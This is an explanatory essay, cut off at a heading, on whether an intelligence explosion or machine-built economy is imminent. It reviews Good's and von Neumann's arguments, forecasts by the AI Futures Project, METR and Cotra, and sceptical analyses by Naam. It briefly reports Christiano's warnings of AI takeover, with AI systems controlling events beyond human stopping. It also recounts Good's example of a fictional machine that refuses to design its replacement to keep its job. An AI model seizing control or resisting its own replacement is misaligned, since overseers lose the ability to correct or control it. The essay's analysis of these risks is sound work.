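# Is an intelligence explosion or a machine-built economy imminent? What experts disagree about and why

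## The question, its terms and the argument behind it

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI so effectively that each improvement comes faster than the last. The idea is about sixty years old, but it has become a practical question because AI companies now use their own models to write code and run experiments for the next ones. A machine-built economy would go further, with machines building and running the mines, power plants, factories and robots that make more machines, and people doing little of the work. Some researchers think both are close. Others expect AI to speed up research without causing an intelligence explosion, and still others think present methods lack something essential.

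Recursive self-improvement, a broader term, means that AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same. It can happen without an explosion, because people may still direct the work at every stage and the improvements may arrive at a steady pace or slow down.

### How developers make and improve a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Nearly all are large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted during training. Development follows a cycle. A researcher has an idea, such as a different way of connecting the network's layers, a cleaner collection of training text or a new way of rewarding correct answers. Engineers turn the idea into code and test it by training small models with and without the change and comparing the results. Many ideas fail at this stage, or help small models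 but not large ones. The developer uses the successful ideas in the main training run, which can occupy many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The developer then tests the finished model for skill and safety, and its failures suggest the next ideas.

AI can help with this cycle at several points. *CS 2881r Week 6 Recursive Self-Improvement*, the notes to a Harvard lecture on AI safety, mentions optimising the design of the network, generating training data and automating research itself. A model that writes code ten times faster than a person speeds up the coding but doesn't shorten the wait for the training run. Much of the current disagreement is about how much faster the whole cycle becomes when AI speeds up only some of its stages.

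Compute is the computing power that developers use to train models, run them and test research ideas. A developer can get a better model by using more compute or through algorithmic progress, meaning methods that give the same capability for less compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress. If a developer trains a model with four times as much compute as last time, using methods that need only a third as much for the same result, effective compute has risen twelvefold. This figure is a simplification, because some methods help only at large scale and so have no single multiplier. A twelvefold rise also doesn't show how much more capable the model will be.

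### Good's argument

The argument for an intelligence explosion is much older than this machinery. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave it its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned as follows.

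1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses every person at every intellectual activity (by definition).
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good did not state the first half of step 4, but the word "explosion" makes little sense without it. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

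Steps 1 to 3 are hard to fault. Step 4 is weaker, because a machine that designs better than people do isn't necessarily able to design something better than itself. It is reasonable to expect that it could, since if people managed to build a machine cleverer than themselves, a cleverer designer ought to manage something similar. But if good ideas become harder to find faster than the designers become cleverer, each successor might be a smaller improvement than the last, or take far more effort. The machines would then keep improving without an intelligence explosion. Good's premises therefore don't support his claim that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

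He gave no speed either. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good imagined people teaching a machine how it was built and asking it to design a larger and far more economical one. He expected an "explosive" development of science to follow, and explained in a note that he meant far faster than ever before. A single large jump in the pace of discovery would fit that description, even if the pace then stayed level. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but the argument does not depend on that guess.

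The argument does depend on engineers being able to build the first machine at an affordable price. The British scientist B. V. Bowden said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of merely ordinary intellect would be uneconomical, but replied that if engineers could build one at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. His 1962 essay develops the same idea at greater length. It says the main problem is to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably reach that of a human baby at many times the expense, and that of the baby Newton or better for a small percentage more. The argument relies heavily on these guesses, which amount to assuming that progress doesn't become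 especially hard at around the human level.

Good considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling, since a brain above a certain size might run into problems of organisation that it could not overcome, as businesses and countries can. He thought it "odds on" that there is no such ceiling. An editor of the volume was more cautious and added a paragraph warning that some scientific problems may be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them. Good also discussed a case from science fiction in which a machine refuses to design its replacement because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that such a machine could still improve itself gradually, by acquiring new equipment, until nobody would recognise it.

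Writers today tend to start from a weaker premise, which replaces "all intellectual activities" with AI research. In *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, an introduction written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines a company whose internal model is better than its best researchers and engineers at improving AI. The model could be poor at diplomacy or poetry. The company could run a great many copies of it day and night, because running a model takes much less compute than training it. The weaker premise brings the starting point nearer, but it doesn't settle whether each improvement is as easy as the last.

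### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

Good's argument only requires a machine that thinks, but someone or something must still build what it designs. The classic account of machines that build machines is *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966) by von Neumann, a mathematician who also shaped the design of the modern computer. He imagined an automaton floating in a large container among an unlimited supply of simple parts. The parts include rigid girders, a "muscle" that contracts, organs that weld or cut joints, and elements that carry and combine signals. His colleague Arthur Burks edited the book after von Neumann's death, partly from a poor transcript of lectures from 1949, so much of the wording is a reconstruction.

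The automaton has a constructor (A), a copier (B) and a control unit (C), and it carries a coded description on a chain of parts that works like a punched tape. If φ(X) is the description of a machine X, the constructor can build X from φ(X) but uses up the description in the process. The control unit first has the copier turn φ(X) into two copies. It then has the constructor build X from one copy, attaches the other copy to X and releases the pair. When X is the automaton itself, A + B + C, the automaton starts with φ(A + B + C) and ends by releasing a second A + B + C with its own copy of φ(A + B + C). If the copier makes three copies instead of two, the parent keeps one and can begin again.

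*From Idea to Reality*, a historical account of self-reproducing machines, explains that such a machine uses its description of itself in two ways. It reads the description as instructions for building, and it copies the description without interpreting it. The description therefore doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on without end.

Von Neumann also proposed a threshold of complexity for machines that build other machines. Below some minimum number of parts, a machine can make only machines simpler than itself. Above it, a machine can make others that are as complex or more so, and the process "can become explosive". This would explain why a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, while living things have had descendants far more complex than themselves. He put the threshold in the millions of parts, but admitted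 that he had no good estimate and no proper definition of complexity.

The design establishes that a machine can make another as complex as itself, but it gives weaker support to the idea that a machine can make a better one. Von Neumann showed that an automaton without an extra device, D, will produce offspring that have it if the description includes D. But a person has to supply the description of D, or it has to arise from a random change to the tape, as a helpful mutation does in biology. The automaton has no way to work out what D should be. In Good's argument, intelligence does this design work, and a machine-built economy would need both design and construction.

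Von Neumann also took the parts for granted and put off the question of energy. He acknowledged that starting from ready-made parts leaves out half the problem, perhaps the more important half. For a real industry, much of that half is mining, refining and making components, and a great deal depends on the industry's closure, the share of its own parts and inputs that it can make itself.

### Three feedback loops

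In 1962 Good imagined asking a machine to design a successor that was both more economical and larger, treating every improvement as the work of one designer. It is clearer to separate the feedback loops by what the machines improve. In software feedback, AI improves its own algorithms and training methods, using existing chips. In chip feedback, AI improves the design and manufacture of the chips it runs on. In industrial feedback, machines build and operate the mines, power plants, factories and robots that make more machines.

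The feedback loops differ greatly in generation time, the time one cycle takes. A better training method can go into the next model within months, without any new construction. A new chip design must go through a fabrication plant, and a new plant takes years to build. Industrial feedback also has to wait for ore, power lines and machine tools.

One loop could therefore run without the others. Software feedback could multiply what existing chips can do several times over while the number of factories hardly changed, then stop because the methods were close to the best possible or because researchers lacked compute for experiments. Chip feedback might continue after software gains ended. Robots no smarter than people would be enough for industrial feedback if they could do ordinary factory and construction work and build more robots. Von Neumann's automata likewise multiply without becoming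 more intelligent. The loops can also strengthen one another, since more factories mean more chips and better AI could mean better robots.

Readers of a forecast therefore have to check what it assumes about the AI at the start. For example, 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes three feedback loops that would follow from an AI able to do a worker's job, but explicitly leaves aside whether or when such an AI will exist. A reader can accept all of this and still think that such an AI is decades away.

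### Acceleration and explosion

In an intelligence explosion, progress keeps accelerating rather than speeding up once. Suppose a measure of progress, such as the efficiency of AI software, doubles every 12 months. That is rapid growth at a constant pace. If AI tools speed up research once, so that each doubling takes 9 months from then on, progress is faster but its pace is constant again. In an explosion, each doubling takes less time than the last: 12 months, then 9, then 7, then perhaps 5 and 4.

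| Doublings so far | Growth | Steady 12 months | One speed-up, to 9 months | Shrinking: 12, 9, 7, 5, 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | month 12 | month 9 | month 12 |
| 2 | 4 times | month 24 | month 18 | month 21 |
| 3 | 8 times | month 36 | month 27 | month 28 |
| 4 | 16 times | month 48 | month 36 | month 33 |
| 5 | 32 times | month 60 | month 45 | month 37 |

After three doublings the single speed-up is still slightly ahead of the explosion. The two are hard to tell apart from total growth up to that point alone, and the difference becomes clear only later. Real measurements are also far noisier than this table. The cycles can't keep getting shorter forever, because each one takes some minimum time.

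Not everyone uses "explosion" for this pattern. Hastings-Woodhouse takes the word to imply a trigger at a specific moment. She also quotes a 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group, which defines an explosion as a feedback loop in which AI does most research and development and makes technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Under that definition, a large enough jump to a new constant pace would count as an explosion, but doubling times that shortened slowly over fifteen years would not.

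### Two measures of progress

Capabilities indexes, which come up constantly in this debate, combine many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one score per model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, publishes one called the ECI. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has an internal version called the AECI. A single benchmark stops being informative once every new model scores near the top, but an index that links easy tests to hard ones can track progress for longer. However, its points have no natural unit, so a ten-point gain among strong models may not be the same practical improvement as a ten-point gain among weak ones.

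A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long skilled people need for a range of tasks, many of them in software, then tests models on the same tasks. If a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, its 50% time horizon is two hours, even if the model finishes in minutes. Its 80% horizon will be shorter, because high reliability is harder to reach on long tasks. Since horizons are measured in hours, we can ask how quickly they double and whether the doubling time is shrinking. But neither measure shows how much of the improvement came from AI's own research work, which is what the claim of an intelligence explosion is about.

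### What "imminent" means

A workable meaning for "imminent" is beginning within about five years of December 2026, or by about the end of 2031. An intelligence explosion could begin in a company's data centres well before it showed up in factories or economic statistics.

Much of the apparent disagreement about dates comes from people dating different events. Hastings-Woodhouse reported in March 2025 that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was confident that his company knew how to build artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person across a wide range of fields. In the same article, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio put superintelligence, a system far beyond human abilities, as little as five years away. She also cited an estimate that AI would go from matching people at AI research to vastly surpassing them in less than a year, which gives a duration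 but no starting date. Altman could be right about artificial general intelligence, and superintelligence could still be slow to arrive. A researcher who expects AI to match the best human AI researchers by 2029 may expect no intelligence explosion, because they think a shortage of compute will then stall progress.

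## The case that an intelligence explosion is about to begin

People who expect an intelligence explosion by about 2028 usually reason from what AI already does inside the companies that build it. Their argument runs like this:

1. AI already makes AI research considerably faster.
2. Each better model makes it faster still, so the next one arrives sooner.
3. Nobody has found an obstacle that would soon stop this.
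4. So within a year or two AI will do the research itself, and progress will accelerate until AI is far more capable than people.

The present argument starts from evidence that AI development is already speeding up, whereas Good had to imagine a machine that surpassed everyone at everything. On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment that estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. Within days, several forecasters had moved their predicted dates earlier.

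### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The best-known forecasts of this kind come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) tells a detailed story in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote it one period at a time, using trend extrapolations and war games, and gave it two endings, a race and a slowdown.

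The group thought 2027 the most likely single year for an explosion, but its forecasters' medians, the dates by which each gave even odds, were later. Many readers mistook 2027 for the median. Scott Alexander, one of the team, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. Alexander's own median was later, and he suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

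The predicted dates then moved later. By August 2025 Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence was the end of 2029. In December the group published a new forecasting model, which used METR's time horizons to estimate when AI could replace a company's programmers. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, by the Japanese technology editor 一色, gives the model's representative dates as May 2031 for that milestone and July 2034 for superintelligence. It attributes the delay to physical limits, such as shortages of electricity and chips, which the earlier model had largely left out. The group also tried cruder methods. For example, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) extrapolates the revenue of frontier AI companies, which was then about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate revenue would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, around the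 end of 2031.

Two months later, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the group's scenario with events and found that its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the forecast pace, a figure the pair raised to about 75% in July. At 65%, the scenario would go from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029, though they expected slower growth in compute and staff to delay this.

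In April 2026 the group brought its forecast dates forward, and in August it brought them slightly further forward and said it thought its evidence had improved. Kokotajlo then gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, had a median estimate of about 2030.

The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all six of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development by much. Under their definition, a company has reached this milestone, roughly, when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

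METR's report influenced Lifland and colleagues more than anything else. They took it to imply that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That figure follows if progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7. Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The speed-up also came five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. This is consistent with a score of 75% on the measurable predictions, since AI can contribute more to research than AI 2027 predicted while benchmarks rise more slowly.

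The group used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, including a simplified model by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI.

| Method | What it assumes or extends | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rate of progress continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Researchers' own estimates of their speed-up keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
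| Automation levels | Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does continue their trend | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | Each ECI point adds more to research speed than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simplified model | Software feedback can sustain an explosion by itself | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures model | Only simulated histories with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 count | February 2027 |

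The research-taste method does not assume any further acceleration. Research taste is skill at choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, and the group thinks AI's present rate of improvement is enough for it to match the best people in 2027. The blogger therandomarchivist reports in *2027* that one version of the calculation gives a 65% chance of this by the end of 2027.

The February 2027 date deserves less weight. The group obtained it by keeping only simulated histories that were very unlikely under its own model, so the date relies on the model in the conditions where it had failed. When the group also required those histories to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later. The group listed possible reasons why the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

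The methods also aren't independent, because the automation figures come from Anthropic and the filtered model uses METR's estimate for Anthropic. If Anthropic is unusual, or its internal measurements are misleading, several of the dates will be wrong for the same reason.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its report or see the unredacted version, published *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) the day after the report appeared. Her central point is that doubling the pace of AI progress requires far more than doubling the speed of researchers.

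Effective compute is the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates, *c* and *a*. If training compute keeps growing at *c*, doubling the total rate to 2*a* + 2*c* requires algorithmic progress to speed up from *a* to 2*a* + *c*. That is a threefold increase if *a* and *c* start out equal, and a 2.5-fold increase if *c* starts at half of *a*. Cotra uses a range of two- to threefold to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it.

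Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter about equally and combines them using a standard economic formula, the Cobb–Douglas function. Research output is then proportional to the square root of the product of labour and compute. With compute held fixed, doubling research output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Doubling overall progress, which requires two to three times the research output, therefore takes four to nine times the labour.

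Her last adjustment is for ideas becoming harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, and the human workforce isn't growing any faster than before, so AI has to supply more and more labour just to keep progress at its new pace. Allowing for several months of this, Cotra estimates that the uplift needed today is perhaps tenfold, but stresses that it could be substantially more or less. Anthropic staff have informally reported an uplift of about twelvefold. A tenfold uplift is more like giving every researcher ten working days in each calendar day than giving them nine assistants, who would get in one another's way.

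If better models keep raising this uplift, the acceleration compounds, and what Cotra calls the naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. But the calculation of today's uplift shows only how much help researchers would need to produce the observed pace, not whether that help will keep growing fast enough for that to happen.

On her own assumptions, accelerating progress further would require a much larger contribution from AI. If algorithms and compute contributed equally at first, doubling overall progress requires a labour uplift of nine. Quadrupling it requires algorithmic progress seven times as fast as before, and so an uplift of 49, which is more than five times as large, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. This is possible if models are improving quickly at research, and a superhuman AI researcher that could run in millions of copies might supply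 far more. But today's uplift looks so impressive because research depends on experimental compute, and that same dependence means the next doubling requires a much larger uplift.

### Patel, Christiano and the comparison with mathematics

Another argument for rapid automation is based on mathematics, where AI went from weak to formidable in about three years. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, expects AI research to follow, and the economist Noah Smith quotes him in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. Patel recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and says that a model has now solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. He thinks much progress in AI comes from finding many overlooked improvements through extreme persistence, which these models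 excel at.

The comparison is strongest where answers can be checked. A proof-checking program can accept or reject a formal proof, and a developer can test a proposed change on small models. A system that gets reliable feedback can make thousands of attempts and learn from the ones that work, so it doesn't need a person's intuition about which will succeed.

However, checking a proof usually takes little time or computing power, while testing a training method can occupy expensive chips for days. Small models are quicker to test, but the results may not hold for large ones. When each attempt takes so much time and computing power, persistence helps less and research taste matters more. Patel's comparison is therefore a good reason to expect rapid gains on problems with quick, reliable tests, but a weaker reason to expect AI to choose the direction of a whole research programme.

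Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training chatbots, makes the same comparison. He was until recently head of safety at the US government's main AI agency and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks for himself. In three lectures in November 2026 (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*), he argued that capabilities would probably grow much faster within a year or two as AI automated AI research the way it had automated mathematics, and that the result could be billions of AI agents better than the best people at almost everything.

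Christiano spoke mainly about the danger of an AI takeover, by which he means AI systems directing events on Earth as people do today, with nobody able to stop them. He told his audience that the risk was high within three years and meaningful even within six to twelve months. If companies developed AI as quickly and easily as they could, he thought the odds of a takeover would be roughly even. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Christiano repeated the short timescale in an interview with Patel and called for a pause until security and the control of AI were much better.

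These estimates are not direct forecasts of an intelligence explosion, because a takeover also requires AI systems to pursue goals that conflict with people's and to succeed. Someone could therefore accept Christiano's view of research speed but reject his estimate of the danger. He acknowledged that no such estimate is based on a quantitative model or a record of similar cases. His lectures carry weight mainly because of his long experience with the subject and his reputation for caution.

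### What developers expect

The companies have been making similar predictions for some time. AI 2027 noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted artificial general intelligence within five years. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI could surpass human intelligence by 2027.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, changed his most likely year for full recursive self-improvement from 2028 to 2027. According to therandomarchivist, Clark had worried that AI might become excellent at coding without learning which experiments were worth running, and he changed his mind partly because of TasteVal, a benchmark of experimental judgement. Performance on TasteVal had been doubling about every three months on a measure based on experimental compute, but only every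 14.6 months on a stricter measure, the quality of the final result on a fixed budget. AI's judgement would improve sixteenfold in a year at the faster rate and less than double at the slower one, so the compute measure supports Clark's move to 2027 much better than the stricter measure does.

Two of Google's leaders were vaguer, and neither gave a date for full automation. Sergey Brin, a co-founder, said on 14 October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", referring to recursive self-improvement. He described researchers and models working together on the next models, so people were still directing the work. Two weeks later the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was already helping Google train and release models faster, and that he expected further acceleration over the next twelve months.

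Such statements should be treated with caution because they help the companies attract investors and staff. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic about progress over the past eighteen months, while most other groups had underestimated it. His rule of thumb is that what the leaders promised in six months took six to eighteen months. Those forecasts concerned improvements in AI under human direction, and their accuracy may not carry over to forecasts of AI replacing the researchers.

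### The September 2026 paper

More than twenty researchers made a more guarded version of the argument in a paper published on 28 September by the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, all writing in a personal capacity. According to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, they warned that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less.

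Their evidence came largely from the companies. The share of approved code at Anthropic that was written by AI rose from low single digits to over 80% between January 2025 and May 2026. The share of research and development that AI carried out under only light human supervision rose from about 1% to 26% in roughly half a year. Hinton and his co-authors noted that "some tentative extrapolations" from trends like these pointed to AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. Once AI reached expert level, a single developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers.

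Automating a months-long project is a lower bar than the AI Futures Project's milestone, because people might still choose the projects and judge the results. The paper is also more open about how its forecast could be wrong. Olson (2026) reported in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that the group considered an explosion far from certain, because a shortage of compute, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns or slow training runs could each prevent it. The group still wanted governments to require independent evaluation and incident reporting, and to prepare ways of pausing some AI work, since there might be little time to do so once an explosion had begun.

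Clark signed this paper two weeks before he settled on 2027. The two positions are consistent, since a person can think an outcome is the most likely one and still far from certain. But his holding both suggests that the guarded and confident versions of the case are closer than the headlines make them seem.

### How much of the argument rests on observation

The claim that AI already speeds up AI research has the best support, but the size of the effect is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. If the pace rose to 1.3 times and AI was responsible for 80% of the increase, AI's contribution would be a speed-up of about 1.24. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for this year, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The dramatic revisions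 therefore depend on the actual speed-up being near the middle of METR's range or higher.

There is less evidence that each model speeds up research more than the last. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic's internal test scores follow a line that became about twice as steep around October 2025. That one change is consistent with a single speed-up, whereas an explosion would keep making the line steeper. But if new ideas get harder to find, as Cotra argues, AI's help may have to keep growing just to keep scores rising at the new rate. AI's share of the research at Anthropic is rising rapidly, which also suggests that this help is growing.

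Evidence from OpenAI gives this view less support. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that from June to October 2026, the length of the real internal research tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than AI 2027 or extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

It is even harder for outsiders to assess whether there is an obvious obstacle, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. thezvi reads METR as having observed no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. One possible bottleneck is compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up, but Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that experimental compute probably contributed. If it did, AI's labour uplift may be smaller than Cotra's estimate,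 and further acceleration would depend more on buying chips.

The last step, from automated research to superintelligence, is entirely extrapolation. Davidson, whose model the AI Futures Project used, treats METR's report as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that an explosion would follow (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). Tadepalli adds that a superhuman AI researcher might still lack the data it needs to master other fields, and that METR's findings have no bearing on this. The AI Futures Project is also less confident about what follows automated research. It forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027, but gives a 35–65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028.

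Critics also complain that the case rests so heavily on one report whose most important evidence is redacted. METR's team said the redactions covered most of what it had found most informative. People who hold this view usually answer that the report confirmed what other evidence already showed. Lifland and colleagues say that many sources influenced them, METR's report most of all. More bluntly, thezvi asks why anyone needed METR to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about themselves for months. He notes that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up six weeks earlier.

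This is a fair answer to the suspicion that METR's result was a fluke, but it is less convincing as independent confirmation, because METR's figures and Anthropic's earlier estimate both depend on measurements made inside the same company. OpenAI's statements come from outside that company, but they describe OpenAI's own models using its own measures. Even thezvi, who accepts most of the case, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks some people are wrong to expect superintelligence that year.

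## The case that AI will speed up research without an explosion

Many people accept that AI is speeding up AI research but don't expect an explosion. They think AI helps to make AI much as iron tools helped smiths to make more iron. The help accumulates, but each gain takes more effort than the last, and research also needs things that intelligence can't supply, such as chips, electricity and time for experiments. Progress could stay fast, or become faster than it is now, without each improvement arriving sooner than the one before.

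The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) compares AI with the Manhattan Project. Los Alamos, where famous physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for only 4% of the project's cost, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein. The plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. Robert Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that the bomb could not have been built without scientists, or by scientists alone.

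The comparison works better for chip and industrial feedback than for software feedback, which needs no new factories. To rule out a software explosion, people who hold this view have to show that software research has its own limits.

### Naam's four arguments

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist known for early forecasts about solar power and batteries, made the most detailed version of this case in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026). He doubts that self-improvement will cause an intelligence explosion without a major conceptual breakthrough. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology has, and thinks it will eventually improve itself without human help. He says AI is already superhuman at games such as chess and is becoming so in formal mathematics.

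He first argues that AI can automate only short pieces of research. OpenAI's models completed 80% of the company's internal research tasks that were about 15 minutes long, whereas benchmark trends suggested they would reach that rate on tasks of about four hours. An AI running a whole research programme would have to link many such tasks over weeks or months. If each task had an 80% chance of success and nobody corrected the failures, ten in a row would succeed only about 11% of the time.

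But agents can catch some of their own mistakes, and the length of the tasks they can complete has been growing exponentially. Naam points out that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. If the length doubled every four months, the gap would close in a little over two years. He responds that progress on OpenAI's real tasks has been much slower than that, so his argument depends heavily on whether the slow growth continues.

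Naam also argues that useful work grows far more slowly than a company's use of AI. Per researcher, OpenAI's use of tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) rose 124-fold, but the number of experiments rose only 1.6-fold. If that relationship held, doubling the number of experiments would take more than a thousand times as many tokens. But the number of experiments is an incomplete measure of research, because AI might help people choose better experiments even if scarce chips keep them from running many more.

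Third, Naam argues that keeping up the current pace takes ever more compute and money, because longer training and longer thinking by the model both have steeply diminishing returns. Anthropic reports that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining its pace, which suggests that much of AI's help goes toward offsetting the rising difficulty of research. Someone who expects an explosion can accept this and still argue that a much better AI would more than make up for that difficulty.

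Finally, Naam saw no acceleration in the public data. But in an assessment of Anthropic published six weeks later, METR judged that AI had caused most of the company's acceleration. In November Naam acknowledged that Anthropic's public results had accelerated too, but said that much of this came from catching up with its competitors. A company that is catching up can improve faster than the frontier without making the frontier move faster. This would explain why the public record looks steadier than Anthropic's, but it isn't a reason to reject METR's judgement about the cause.

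Overall, Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In a simplified example where each improvement leads to another one-fifth as large, a 10% gain would bring a further 2%, then 0.4%, and the total would level off at about 12.5%. If the loop were five times stronger, each improvement would lead to another of equal size, and the gains would never die out.

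In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Wu (2026) reached a similar conclusion from a rough calculation. The feedback is currently too weak to sustain an acceleration, but it appears to be strengthening. If so, Naam's conclusion could hold in 2026 but not by 2028. Wu also notes that AI might improve more at AI research benchmarks than at other valuable work, in which case test scores could accelerate much more than AI's usefulness. Separately, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, finds that the most extreme kind of runaway growth is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest.

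### Swarms of agents

A company can get more research labour without better models by running more copies of the ones it has. OpenAI had about 10,000 agents working at once during the 88-hour run that produced its Navier–Stokes result. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam asks how much each extra agent contributes.

Forecasters often assume that research labour contributes a lot to progress. In a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Alan Chan and colleagues, including Hinton and Bengio, assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, before accounting for improvements getting harder to find.

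Naam compares these assumptions with weaker returns. Doubling output takes four times as many agents if output grows as the square root of their number, and 1,024 times as many if it grows as their number raised to the power 0.1. Logarithmic returns are weaker still, because each tenfold increase in agents adds the same fixed amount of output. In the experiments he reviewed, the clearest results for large teams showed logarithmic or worse returns on hard problems. Extra agents let a team solve many problems sooner, but did much less to help it solve harder ones.

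Logarithmic returns could not sustain software feedback if, as is commonly assumed, each doubling of software efficiency requires a fixed percentage more research than the last. Suppose each doubling lets a company run twice as many agents, which adds 10 units to its research output, but the next doubling requires 10% more research. Output would rise from 100 to 110, 120 and 130, while the research required would rise from 100 to 110, 121 and 133, and the gap would keep growing.

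The experiments are limited evidence about an explosion. As Naam notes, they tested copies of existing models, whereas Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" consists of minds better than Nobel Prize winners. AI research also contains many separate problems that agents can work on in parallel, and solving them sooner would shorten the generation time even if no agent became cleverer. The swarm results are strongest as evidence that enormous numbers of today's agents could not make the conceptual breakthroughs Naam thinks an explosion needs.

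Naam says he may be underestimating AI, as many forecasters have before him. He wants his estimates recalculated as companies release better data. He says his case would weaken if AI made major conceptual breakthroughs or if agents became much better at dividing up hard problems.

### Weak and strong recursion

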